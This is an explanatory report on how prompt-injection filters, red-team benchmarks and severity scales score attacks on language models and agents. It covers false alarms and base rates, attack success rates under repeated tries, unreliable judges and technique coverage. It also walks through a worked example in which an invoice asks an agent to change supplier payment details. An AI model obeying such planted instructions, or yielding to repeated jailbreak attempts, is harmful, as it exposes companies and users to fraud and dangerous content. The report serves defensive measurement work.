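One test used conversations with eight user messages each and measured three signals: how far the topic drifts, how much sensitive information accumulates, and whether the model becomes more willing to comply. A weighted average of the three, with fixed weights, ranked an attack above a harmless conversation only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Language models that read the whole transcript ranked them almost perfectly. However, the conversations came from templates, and one of those models, Llama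 Guard 3, fell to about 70 percent on attacks written by people.

### Counting attempts by one account

Attackers usually need many attempts, so a system can also count suspicious inputs from the same user across conversations. Mishra and colleagues report that production systems often end a session after repeated violations. *Peak + Accumulation* compares its approach to risk-based alerting in the security software Splunk, where every anomaly adds to a running score.

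Counting flags per account can turn a weak filter into a strong one. Suppose a filter flags 10 percent of attack attempts and 1 percent of harmless inputs. An attacker who makes 100 attempts collects 10 flags on average, and an ordinary user who sends 100 inputs collects one. If the system suspends an account at the fifth flag, it stops 98 percent of these attackers and 0.3 percent of ordinary users. These percentages assume that flags are independent. In practice, the same novelist or security teacher will set off the filter repeatedly, so the false alarms fall on a few people, who are likely to lose their accounts.

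The limit also has to depend on how much people use the system. An ordinary user with 1,000 inputs collects ten flags on average, as many as the attacker did in 100 attempts. Using the rate of flags per input, or a count that expires after some time, avoids punishing people for heavy use.

Whether an account is suspended before an attack succeeds depends on how often attacks on the model succeed. Suppose the filter blocks every attempt it flags, and whether an attempt is flagged is independent of whether it would otherwise succeed. Against a model on which 0.5 percent of attempts succeed, the lowest rate in the public competition, an attacker has about a 20 percent chance of succeeding before the fifth flag. At 8.5 percent, the highest rate, the chance is 94 percent. Counting by account is therefore most useful for protecting models that are already hard to attack.

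Attackers can also open several accounts. With indirect injection, the account belongs to the victim, who received the text through their inbox or a web search. Counting by user would suspend the person the system was supposed to protect, so the system would have to count by sender or website instead.

Repetition is also an ambiguous signal. *Peak + Accumulation* adds a bonus of 0.7 for near-identical messages, which is equal to the blocking threshold. By the formula, a user who sends a long, harmless question four times with small corrections scores at least 0.7 even if no pattern matches, so the filter blocks the conversation.

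### Letting the strongest finding dominate

Barach's damped rule is a compromise between taking the maximum and adding everything up. Suppose the resume filter finds three signals, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3:

after the first finding: 0.60

after the second: 0.60 + ½ × 0.3 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.66

after the third: 0.66 + ½ × 0.3 × (1 − 0.66) = 0.71

A plain sum would be 1.2, capped at 1, so this resume would get the same score as one with three findings of 0.9. The damped score of 0.71 leaves room for stronger evidence to score higher. But the second weak finding still raises the score just past 0.70, which changes the verdict from suspicious to malicious.

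In Barach's test of 104 synthetic resumes, the filter detected 68 of 72 injections and flagged none of the 32 clean documents. The four it missed were all in plain view and used unfamiliar wording. It detected every injection hidden from human readers, even those with unfamiliar wording, because hidden text is unusual in a resume whatever it says. Most of the filter's success came from this one signal, and to get past it, an attacker has to leave the instruction where a recruiter can see it.

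The 32 clean resumes are too few to show much about false alarms. A filter that wrongly flagged 9 percent of clean resumes would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 32. Barach chose the weights by hand, without calibrating them on real applications, and recommends sending flagged resumes to a person instead of rejecting them.

### Harmless text with suspicious words

Counting causes false alarms when harmless text contains several signals. Li and Liu (2024) created a test for this, called NotInject, in *InjecGuard*. They looked for trigger words, such as "ignore", that rank much higher by frequency in collections of injections than in ordinary prompts, and had a language model and three people remove irrelevant ones. A language model then wrote harmless sentences with the remaining words, and people checked them. The test has 339 prompts, split equally among those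 with one, two and three trigger words.

Every alarm on NotInject is false. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, repeated the test with newer detectors, including their own, LLaDA-Guard.

| Share of harmless prompts flagged | One word | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 (2024 test) | 23.9% | 52.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o as a judge (2024 test) | 4.4% | 14.2% | 21.2% |
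| Granite Guardian (2026 test) | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard (2026 test) | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| Llama Guard 4 (2026 test) | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
| LLaDA-Guard (2026 test) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These detectors are all trained models that don't explicitly count words, but most of them raised more false alarms as the number of trigger words increased. Granite Guardian flagged 2 prompts with one trigger word, 6 with two and 12 with three, so its false alarm rate rose sixfold, though these numbers are small.

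The number of trigger words may not explain the whole increase, because the topics also change. Everyday questions make up 58 of the 113 prompts with one trigger word but 19 of those with three, while technical questions rise from 16 to 41. Some detectors may flag technical text more often, regardless of how many trigger words it contains.

The lower rates in 2026 also don't prove that injection detectors improved. The newer detectors look for unsafe content rather than injections, and a prompt can contain the word "ignore" without being unsafe. Li and Liu's test, NotInject, contains no attacks, so a program that never flags anything would get a perfect result. Llama Guard 3, an older detector of the same kind, flagged only one of the 339 prompts, but it caught just 28 percent of injections when tested on actual attacks.

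LLaDA-Guard is interesting because of how it uses the words. It computes how well each of two labels explains the text:

score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

The model estimates these probabilities by hiding some of the words and measuring how well it can predict them from the rest of the text under each label. The score still adds up evidence from many words, like the likelihood sum in a spam filter, but each word's contribution depends on the words around it. For example, "ignore" in "ignore this warning in my code" can count differently from "ignore" in an attack.

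LLaDA-Guard still raised false alarms on PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about killing mosquitoes. It flagged 12 percent of them, compared with 5 percent for Llama Guard 3 and 72 percent for one version of Granite Guardian.

The purpose of an application also affects the results. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) put the trigger words from NotInject into ordinary requests to six kinds of assistant, for travel, shopping, programming and other tasks. The detectors' false-positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The detector with no false alarms missed every attack, and the one that caught every attack flagged all or nearly all the harmless requests in five of the six applications. Kholkar and Ahuja also trained separate detectors for three of the applications, which missed at most 0.15 percent of attacks and flagged at most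 2.05 percent of harmless requests. The test was easier for these detectors because the same process generated their training examples and the test examples.

### Can better weights remove the false alarms?

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) combined NotInject with 339 injections, so the same test measured both missed attacks and false alarms. They evaluated LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit that uses the ProtectAI-v2 classifier. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 5 percent of the NotInject prompts, it caught one of the 339 injections (0.29 percent). When the threshold allowed false alarms on only 1 percent, it caught none. The same detector was among the best on a larger test with ordinary harmless prompts, so a good result on that kind of test doesn't mean that a filter can tell an attack from a conversation about attacks.

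A much simpler model, a logistic regression on the frequencies of words and word pairs, did better on the difficult test. With weights learned from 694 prompts, it caught 54 percent of the injections at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. As with the firewall rules, learned weights can make counting competitive, even where trigger words are everywhere. However, Akinrele and Gowda suspect that the wording of the attacks and harmless prompts differs in ways that are easy to learn, so the result may depend on this particular pairing. On a broader test, with harmful requests and everyday instructions, the same model caught only 28 percent at the same false-positive rate.

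The researchers also designed a hand-weighted score meant to correct the usual faults of counting. It adds extra points for some combinations of signals. Weak signals, such as a request for step-by-step instructions, add nothing unless there is stronger evidence. The score drops if the text seems to discuss attacks for research or teaching, but only when there is no strong sign of an attack. Otherwise, an attacker could cancel the evidence by mentioning a research project.

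Adding the hand-weighted score to a trained language classifier helped only slightly. On the broader test, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the classifier caught 43.6 percent of the harmful requests on its own and 45.6 percent with the score added.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Whether a false-positive rate of about 1 percent is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. In the test of *Peak + Accumulation*, 81.5 percent of the flagged conversations were attacks. This share is called precision, and it was high because attacks made up 5.5 percent of the test. For recall r, false-positive rate f and a share p of attacks in the traffic,

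precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack. A million conversations then contain 100 attacks, and a filter with a recall of 90.8 percent catches about 91. It also flags 1.20 percent of the other 999,900, or about 12,000. About 91 of the 12,090 flagged conversations are attacks, a precision of 0.75 percent.

| Share of attacks | Attacks caught per million | False alarms per million | Precision |
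|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% (the test) | 50,100 | 11,400 | 81.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,080 | 11,900 | 43% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 908 | 12,000 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91 | 12,000 | 0.75% |

The filter catches fewer attacks when there are fewer to catch, but the number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row. The filter is equally accurate in every row, but in the last row more than 99 percent of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong.

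The share of real inputs that are attacks varies between applications, and few operators know theirs. Resume screening is one of the few applications where it has been measured, at around 1 percent. At that rate, about 100 of 10,000 resumes would contain hidden injections, and Barach's filter would catch about 94 of them if its recall were the same on real documents. If it also wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other resumes, 99 honest applicants would make up about half of everyone flagged.

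If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, a filter with the same recall reaches 50 percent precision only if it flags no more than about one harmless conversation in 11,000. Showing that a filter is this accurate takes a large test. As a rule of thumb, a filter that raises no false alarms on n harmless texts probably has a true false-alarm rate below 3 / n. LLaDA-Guard raised none on the 339 NotInject prompts, so its rate on prompts of that kind could still be as high as 0.9 percent. Supporting a rate of one in 11,000 would take about 33,000 harmless texts without a single false alarm. The rate should be lower on ordinary traffic, which contains fewer trigger words than NotInject, but a test of 339 prompts can't establish how much lower.

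Blocking can be justified even when precision is low. With about 132 false alarms for every attack caught, blocking all flagged conversations is worthwhile if the expected harm from a missed attack is more than 132 times the harm from blocking a benign conversation.

A fast filter can also be used to select conversations for a closer check. In the example, flagged conversations make up 1.2 percent of the traffic but contain 91 percent of the attacks, so an attack is about 75 times as likely among them as in the traffic as a whole. Suppose a slower check examines only those conversations, catches 90 percent of the attacks among them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. If its mistakes are independent of the filter's, 82 of the original 100 attacks and about 120 harmless conversations remain flagged, and precision rises from 0.75 percent to 40 percent.

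## How do red-team benchmarks and severity scales score attacks?

An operator who knows how many alarms are real still needs to know how often the attacks work and how much harm they do. Evidence on how often attacks work comes mostly from red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers often use a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks, and report an attack success rate. To rate harm, security teams use severity scales, some of which add up grades much as a filter adds up signals.

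### What an attack success rate counts

Attack success rate is usually the share of goals that the attacker reached, rather than the share of attacks that succeeded. A goal can be a harmful request that the model should refuse, or an action that an agent should not take. If the attacker gets several tries at each goal, the tester can count every try, count only the first, or treat the goal as reached if any try succeeded. The tester can score each try as a success or failure, or give it a grade. A program can check whether an agent sent an email, but it usually takes a person or a language model to judge whether an answer gives real help.

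In the invented example below, three attacks each get five tries at four tasks. A judge grades each success from 0 to 1 for how useful it is to the attacker. Each success scores 0.3 for attack A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for C, and each failure scores 0.

| Attack | Successes on the four tasks | Success per try | Tasks with any success | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.15 |
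| B | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 25% | 100% | 0.10 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 0 | 45% | 75% | 0.36 |

Each attack ranks first on one measure. The success rate per try matters most if the attacker has a single chance, and the share of tasks with at least one success matters most if the attacker can keep trying. The expected harm of a single input depends on the chance that this input works. A success rate over many tries overstates that chance, but it better indicates how exposed a system is to a persistent attacker.

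None of the columns accounts for how much harm each task could do. If the first three tasks make an assistant add emoji to a summary and the fourth makes it send out a customer database, only B did serious damage, although it has the lowest rate per try and the lowest average grade.

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces a jailbreak benchmark whose main measure is the "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety in normal use and under attack. The gap shows how much the attacks reduce safety, but it can't rank models by safety. A model that answers safely 98 percent of the time in normal use and 88 percent under attack has a gap of 10 points. A model whose rate falls from 80 to 75 percent has a gap of 5 points, but it is less safe in both conditions.

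### When success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and the estimates must be accurate. A medical trial that compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another would fail the first condition, however many patients it enrolled.

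The main example from Chouldechova and colleagues is a comparison that Huang and colleagues published in 2023. On Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, an attack called Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89 percent, and an older attack, GCG, had 31 percent. But Generation Exploitation had 392 tries at each request, eight under each of 49 model settings, and a scoring model picked the best response. GCG improved its text over 500 steps and then got one response. If a request has a 1 percent chance of success per try, at least one of 392 independent tries succeeds 98 percent of the time, so the two figures do not show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also scoring GCG on the best of 392 versions from its search.

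Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition achieves by itself. Another team had tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries per request, but had given the unmodified requests only one try. With one try, the unmodified requests succeeded 31 percent of the time on the 7B version of Llama 2. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes the model's answers more random, and 83 percent succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88 percent on this model, and most of the others less than 60 percent. The teams used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of the apparent power of the more elaborate methods may have come from the extra tries.

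### More tries and more variants

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that the number of tries can reverse the ranking of jailbreak methods. They tested eight methods on 50 harmful requests, using three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B). On Vicuna, a method that rewrites requests succeeded on 64 percent of them with up to 25 responses per request, while one that uses a fictional scenario succeeded on 32 percent with one response per request. When each had at most five responses, the fictional scenario succeeded on 66 percent and rewriting on 16 percent. The limit also reduced the rewriting method from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

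In a separate test, the researchers sent the 50 requests to Llama 2-7B without any jailbreak, 100 times each, at the default setting of a popular program for running models. None had succeeded when they sent each request once. After 100 tries, a language model acting as judge found at least one successful answer for 50 percent of the requests. One of the researchers, checking informally, found about 42 percent. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing, at least for a model as old and small as this one.

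An attacker can also vary the attack instead of repeating it. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* found that three framings together succeeded on 88 percent of requests to Mistral-7B. On the even smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the best framing succeeded on 75 percent of requests, and all three together succeeded on 93 percent. The paper also tested an attack that disguises requests with a code, using 36 combinations of settings on 100 requests.

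| Model | Average over 36 settings | Best setting | At least one of the 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The three columns describe an attacker who picks a setting at random, one who already knows the best setting, and one who tries them all. Reporting only the best setting overstates the attack's typical success and understates what an attacker could achieve by trying every setting. As with the three framings, some of the gain in the last column may come from the extra tries.

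### Who decides that an attack worked

Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges. The first searches for phrases typical of a refusal and counts every other answer as a success. The second is a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers. The third is the language model Qwen3-30B, which follows the published instructions of a benchmark called StrongREJECT. It decides whether the answer is a refusal (r is 1 if so and 0 if not) and grades how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the answer is, each from 1 to 5:

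score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

An answer counts as a success if it scores above 0.5, so an answer with middling grades of 3 and 3 narrowly fails.

The judges' scores differed most for an attack that translates requests into less widely spoken languages. Across the three models, the phrase search counted 96.0 percent of the attack's attempts as successes, the classifier 62.7 percent and Qwen3-30B 2.7 percent. The attack ranked first among the eight under the phrase search and the classifier, and last under Qwen3-30B. Nguyen and colleagues read the answers selected for the classifier on Vicuna and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, which neither refused the request nor helped with it.

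The researchers did not check the verdicts of Qwen3-30B, the strictest judge, against independent labels, so they may be wrong. The model also helped write the prompts for the attack it ranked first. This persuasion attack succeeded 52.7 percent of the time according to Qwen3-30B and 6.7 percent according to the classifier.

Repeated tries make a judge's mistakes matter more. If a judge wrongly counts 1 percent of failed answers as successes, and the mistakes are independent, it has a 63 percent chance of making at least one such mistake in 100 failed answers. In the test with 100 tries per request, the phrase search gave a success rate of 100 percent, twice the figure from Qwen3-30B. Some of the answers it accepted were incoherent.

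Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge can also make two equally safe systems look different. For a single try at each goal, the expected result is

measured rate = (share of real successes recognised) × true rate + (share of failures miscounted) × (1 − true rate)

In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is correct 80 percent of the time on both. On the first system, the judge recognises 76 percent of successes and miscounts 16 percent of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46 percent. On the second, it recognises 90 percent and miscounts 30 percent, so the measured rate is 60 percent. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference in its errors. The difference can arise in practice because one model may refuse in an unusual style that the judge mistakes for compliance.

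A high attack success rate is also weak evidence that a model is dangerous if the requests are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless.

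### How many techniques work

A success rate also does not show whether an attacker succeeded with many techniques or repeated one. In their work on the automated attacker AUTOPI, Damianakis and Psounis therefore report technique coverage, the share of the 34 known techniques in the PIAtlas list that appear in at least one successful attack.

Coverage matters because an attacker needs only one technique that works. Suppose a model gives in to each of nine techniques in 5 percent of scenarios and to a tenth in 80 percent. A benchmark that uses all ten equally often reports a success rate of 12.5 percent, and one that omits the tenth reports 5 percent. An attacker who discovers the tenth succeeds 80 percent of the time. For a model's survival rate, the share of scenarios in which it resists, the general rule is

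lowest survival rate among the techniques tested ≥ lowest survival rate among all techniques

A model's worst result in a test matches its worst result across all techniques only if the test includes a technique against which the model does worst. Leaving out techniques can therefore make a model look more robust than it is, but never less robust.

Damianakis and Psounis compared several attackers against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 949 scenarios for agents that use tools. They ran AUTOPI once with a strategy designed for coverage and once with one designed for success. The comparison also included PIMiner and another automated attacker, Climbing the Hill.

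| Attacker | Attack success rate | Techniques with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |
| AUTOPI, for success | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| AUTOPI, for coverage | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

The attacker with the lowest success rate succeeded with the largest number of different techniques. If developers trained a model only on the successes of Climbing the Hill, its training data would contain few examples of many other techniques. Training on a narrow set of attacks can make a model more vulnerable to others. In one experiment that Damianakis and Psounis cite, training on attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7 to 30.7 percent.

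The two measures can also rank defences differently. ASPIRE, another red-teaming system, counts distinct vulnerabilities. Of three defences it tested, PI-Guard lowered the success rate the most but removed only 12.5 percent of the vulnerabilities, while MELON removed 18.8 percent.

AUTOPI has an advantage on this measure because it uses PIAtlas to write its attacks. The researchers labelled every attacker's successes the same way, regardless of what the attacker had intended. They also compared equal samples of 98 successes, and AUTOPI's lead shrank. It covered 22.9 techniques, against 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. Low coverage can mean that there were few successes to label. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust model, AUTOPI succeeded in 6 of 97 scenarios and covered nine techniques.

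Coverage is also a count, but of techniques across many attacks instead of within one. A technique gets the same credit whether it appears in one successful attack or 500, and whether the attack deleted a calendar entry or emptied an account. If a successful text contains three techniques, all three get credit, even if only one was necessary. Coverage is most useful for finding gaps in a test. MLCommons (2026) lists the inclusion of attacks from every branch of its taxonomy among the priorities for its jailbreak benchmark.

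### Scoring an attack by stage

An attack on an agent has to succeed at several steps, and a benchmark can record how far it got. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, derived six labels from the records of LLMail-Inject, the competition with a simulated email assistant. The labels record whether the assistant retrieved the attacker's email, whether the email got past the defence, whether the assistant called a tool, whether the resulting message had the right destination, whether it had the right content, and whether the attack succeeded completely.

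| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 370,724 | 90,916 |
| Email retrieved | 97.74% | 99.88% |
| Defence bypassed | 50.62% | 48.50% |
| Tool called | 11.11% | 6.31% |
| Full success | 0.814% | 0.337% |

These figures help show where attacks fail. Across both phases, the defence detected about half of the submissions after retrieval, and another 47 percent got past it but did not lead to a tool call.

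The stages do not measure degrees of harm. If a benchmark gave a quarter of a point for each of the four stages in the table, the average submission would score 0.40 in phase 1 and 0.39 in phase 2, although the rate of full success fell by more than half. An email that the assistant retrieves and then ignores has passed one or two stages without having any effect. Even a message sent to the wrong address may give the attacker nothing, although it could still be a leak if it contains private data, and counting stages does not take the message's contents into account.

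The labels also don't form a strict sequence. About 10 percent of all submissions led to a tool call, but according to Hashmi and colleagues' breakdown of outcomes, only about 1.7 percent did so undetected. The defence therefore caught most submissions that led to a tool call, but a count of stages would still rank them above undetected ones that led to no call. About 42 percent of the undetected tool calls achieved everything the attacker wanted.

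Full success was very hard to predict from the text. Hashmi and colleagues trained a classifier on phase 1, tested it on phase 2, and measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The classifier scored 0.000 for full success, and 0.024 when the researchers chose the best threshold with hindsight. It scored 0.457 for predicting whether a submission would get past the defence.

### Adding up dimensions of severity

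A severity scale can grade several aspects of a threat and combine the grades. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) does this for skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. A language model grades each skill from 0 to 3 on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Weight | What a grade of 3 means |
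|---|---|---|
| Instruction fidelity risk | 2 | Outside text can easily hijack the skill |
| Blast radius | 2 | Harm can spread to other systems or organisations |
| Chain amplification | 2 | The skill makes other skills much more dangerous |
| Data gravity | 1.5 | The skill handles secrets such as private keys |
| Action irreversibility | 1.5 | The skill does things that nobody can undo, such as payments |

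The Skill Agentic Risk Score is the weighted sum of the grades, divided by 2.7 so that the maximum is 10. A score below 4 means "benign", a score from 4 to 6.9 means "suspicious", and a score of 7 or more means "malicious".

A skill with the top grade on one of the three heaviest dimensions and zero on the others scores 2 × 3 / 2.7 = 2.2, which is classed as benign. The top grade on two of them gives 4.4, and on all three gives 6.7, which is still only classed as suspicious. Six points of weighted risk add the same amount to the score whether they come from one extreme grade or several mild ones.

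A realistic threat could get a low score because of this gap. A skill might do nothing except copy its user's private key and send it to a thief. It handles the most sensitive kind of data, and nobody can undo the theft, so it gets a 3 on both dimensions. But it takes no outside text that could hijack it, harms only its own user and needs no other skill, so its score is 3.3, the same as a skill graded 1 on every dimension. A language model might well grade it higher than a strict reading of the definitions suggests, but the formula does not prevent the low score.

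The scale's lower threshold matters more than the upper one because a skill with a benign score never reaches the sandbox test. Skills that look suspicious can go on to a sandbox, where the researchers run them and watch what they do. The final verdict "malicious" requires evidence from that test.

Hossain and colleagues explain that data sensitivity and irreversibility get less weight because they amplify the impact of an attack but are not ways of attacking. That is a reason to multiply by these factors rather than add them with a smaller weight. The sensitivity of a skill's data should contribute nothing to the expected harm if an attacker has no way to exploit the skill, and a great deal if the skill is easy to exploit. In a sum, it contributes the same number of points in both cases.

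The weights also barely change the published results. The seven categories of malicious skills have average scores from 5.1 to 6.6, calculated from their average grades, while harmless skills average 1.7. Weighting all five dimensions equally would change each of these averages by less than 0.1. The dimensions rise and fall together, so the score separates the malicious groups from the harmless one on average but distinguishes much less between kinds of malicious skill.

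In the researchers' test, the full system flagged all 78 malicious skills (six as malicious and 72 as suspicious) and none of the 22 harmless ones. This is evidence for the system as a whole, not for the weights, and the labels may be less reliable than they sound. The paper calls all 78 skills confirmed malicious, but its appendix says the marketplace had labelled the skills in the collection malicious, suspicious or benign.

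The scores also depend heavily on which language model does the grading. With Qwen2.5-32B, the average score was 5.1 and 95 percent of the skills were rated vulnerable. With Mixtral-8x7B, the average was 1.7 and the share was 35 percent. If 95 of the 100 skills were rated vulnerable, at least 17 of the 22 harmless ones were among them. The paper does not explain how this fits with its report of no false alarms.

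### DREAD, CVSS and newer scales

Older scales have similar problems. DREAD, from ordinary software security, averages five grades out of 10, for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. An attack that does the worst possible damage but gets a 2 on everything else scores 3.6, while a nuisance with a damage grade of 1 and a 9 on everything else scores 7.4.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied DREAD and three other scales to 56 attacks on language models. They used three language models to generate the grades, then checked the reasoning and averaged the results. The eight prompt injections scored between 6.2 and 8.0 on DREAD, and six scored 7.2 or more. Their damage grades were all 7 or 8.

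The researchers concluded that the scales can't distinguish such attacks well enough. Similar scores alone don't prove this, since some of the attacks may be about equally dangerous, and averaging three models' grades tends to narrow the range. But the researchers were also grading techniques from research papers, without a particular target, so they couldn't know what a hijacked assistant could do.

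The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws, was another of the four. It scores a flaw by how an attacker reaches it, how hard it is to exploit, and how it affects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. Some of these criteria hardly distinguish attacks on language models. For example, 55 of the 56 were rated as reaching the flaw over the network. Still, the scores for the eight injections ranged from 5.9 to 9.3, much more widely than on DREAD.

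The current version, CVSS 4.0, looks up scores in a table instead of simply adding up points. According to Hossain and colleagues, it sorts the answers into six groups, finds their combination in a table of 270 scores, and then adjusts the score downward for less severe cases. A table can give a dangerous combination a score that no fixed set of weights would produce. For the skills they studied, however, CVSS gave average scores of only 1.8 for data exposure and 2.3 for software supply-chain attacks. Hossain and colleagues consider these scores too low because CVSS does not capture how skills combine or how easily text can hijack them.

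Several organisations have since proposed scales for AI. The OWASP project's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) covers agents and is meant to help organisations decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or shut it down. According to Spektion, a security company, AIVSS combines the CVSS 4.0 score of a known flaw, a separate score for the risks of agents, a threat multiplier and a factor for existing protections. Unlike an added term, a multiplier can scale the whole score up or down. AIVSS was still at version 0.8 in mid-2026. Because its calculation begins with a published software flaw, it suits rating a system better than rating an email that has just arrived.

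0DIN, which pays people to report flaws in AI models, proposes a severity scale for jailbreaks in *Jailbreak Evaluation*. Severity rises with the number of models and vendors affected and with how easily people can adapt the jailbreak to other purposes. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) adds scores from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content a model produces, from copyrighted text to help with chemical and biological threats. These scores feed into an overall score from 0 to 10. A scale that emphasises how many models and vendors are affected needs some other way to rank a jailbreak that gets one model to help with a biological weapon above one that gets ten models to reproduce song lyrics.

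Anthropic has also published an early draft of a jailbreak severity framework that it developed with outside partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* dates the proposal to June 30, 2026, and describes it as an attempt to reach industry consensus.

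## How would a score based on what the input tries to unlock work?

Severity scales for jailbreaks rate a flaw after somebody has reported it. An operator could apply the same idea to each input as it arrives, and score it by what an attacker would gain if the system complied. The procedure has five steps:

1. Identify the capability that the input asks for, such as sending a message, changing a record or explaining how to make something dangerous.
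2. Check whether the system can supply it.
3. Rate the harm by how far it could spread, whether anyone could reverse it and who would suffer from it.
4. Check whether the request came from the user or from an outside text.
5. Allow the request, refuse it, or hold it until a person confirms it.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, has terms for the second and third steps. An agent's "reachable surface" is the data and systems it can access, what it can do with them, and where it can send information. Its "effective blast radius" is the damage it could still cause with every security control working. Its "maximum completed effect" is the most consequential thing it can do before an independent decision is needed. An agent that drafts refunds for a manager to approve has a smaller maximum completed effect than one that pays them, even if both read the same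 emails.

The third step should not simply add up its ratings, because a low rating for reach could then offset a high one for permanence, as it can in the scale for agent skills. A table that gives each combination its own rating avoids this.

The fourth step changes the likelihood of an attack but not its severity. A finance manager who asks an assistant to change a supplier's bank details is probably doing routine work. The same request inside a supplier's document is more suspicious, though the possible loss is the same. It is less reassuring that a request comes from the user if the harm would fall on other people, since a user who asks for help with a weapon, for example, may well be the attacker.

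Signals still help the operator estimate how likely an input is to be an attack. Tests of the model show how often such attacks work, and the second and third steps give the severity. The operator multiplies these three quantities to get the expected harm.

### Two inputs, scored both ways

Suppose a company's accounts assistant receives two inputs. In the first, a user types four phrases telling the model to override its instructions, then asks for a poem. The second is a supplier's invoice with a polite sentence asking the company to change the payment details on file.

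A count-based filter gives each override phrase a weight of 0.3. The first input has four such phrases, so it scores 1.2, capped at 1, if the filter adds the weights, and 0.76 if it combines them with noisy-OR. Both scores exceed a threshold of 0.7, so the filter blocks the poem. The invoice matches no rule and scores zero.

| Step | Override phrases and a poem | Polite sentence in an invoice |
|---|---|---|
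| Capability requested | Writing a short text | Changing where payments go |
| Can the system supply it? | Yes | Yes |
| Reach | One conversation | Every later payment to the supplier |
| Can anyone reverse the harm? | Yes | Often not, once the money has gone |
| Who suffers? | Hardly anyone | The company and its supplier |
| Who asked? | The user | An outside document |
| Decision | Allow | Hold the change until the supplier confirms it |

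The assistant can still process the rest of the invoice, because only the change to the payment details needs confirmation. A filter that classifies whole texts would have to block the entire document.

The second rating depends on the agent. Suppose, for example, that 5 percent of such requests in invoices are fraudulent and the agent obeys 20 percent of the fraudulent ones.

| Input and system | Likelihood of attack | Likelihood that it works | Severity | Expected harm |
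|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | 90% | 50% | $1 | $0.45 |
| Invoice; agent can change details and pay | 5% | 20% | $40,000 | $400 |
| Invoice; a clerk approves changes and misses 1 bad one in 10 | 5% | 2% | $40,000 | $40 |
| Invoice; agent can only write summaries | 5% | 20% | $50 | $0.50 |

The invoice has the same wording in all three rows, and a count-based filter always scores it zero. If the agent can pay, the expected harm is nearly 900 times that of the poem. If it can only write summaries, the two are about equal, because the worst result is a summary that repeats false details already in the invoice. The clerk lowers the likelihood that the attack works, while removing the payment tool lowers the severity. An operator who records only the combined score can't tell which kind of protection the system has.

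The ranking doesn't depend on exact estimates. Even if only one such request in 1,000 were fraudulent, the expected harm with an agent that makes payments would still be $8, about 18 times that of the poem.

### Rating what the agent can do

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) argues that the impact of an injection depends on what the agent can do with its tools and permissions. Current defences make injections less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that they fail. The paper therefore recommends relying mainly on limits to the agent's actions rather than on detectors that inspect its input.

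Their method, MATRA, starts from what an organisation could lose. The assessor lists assets such as databases and passwords, and rates the impact of a breach of each as low, moderate or high. For every serious outcome, the assessor then lists the objectives an attacker must achieve, and the possible paths to each one. An attacker will choose the easiest path to an objective but has to achieve all the objectives, so

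likelihood of the outcome = lowest, over the objectives, of the likelihood of the easiest path

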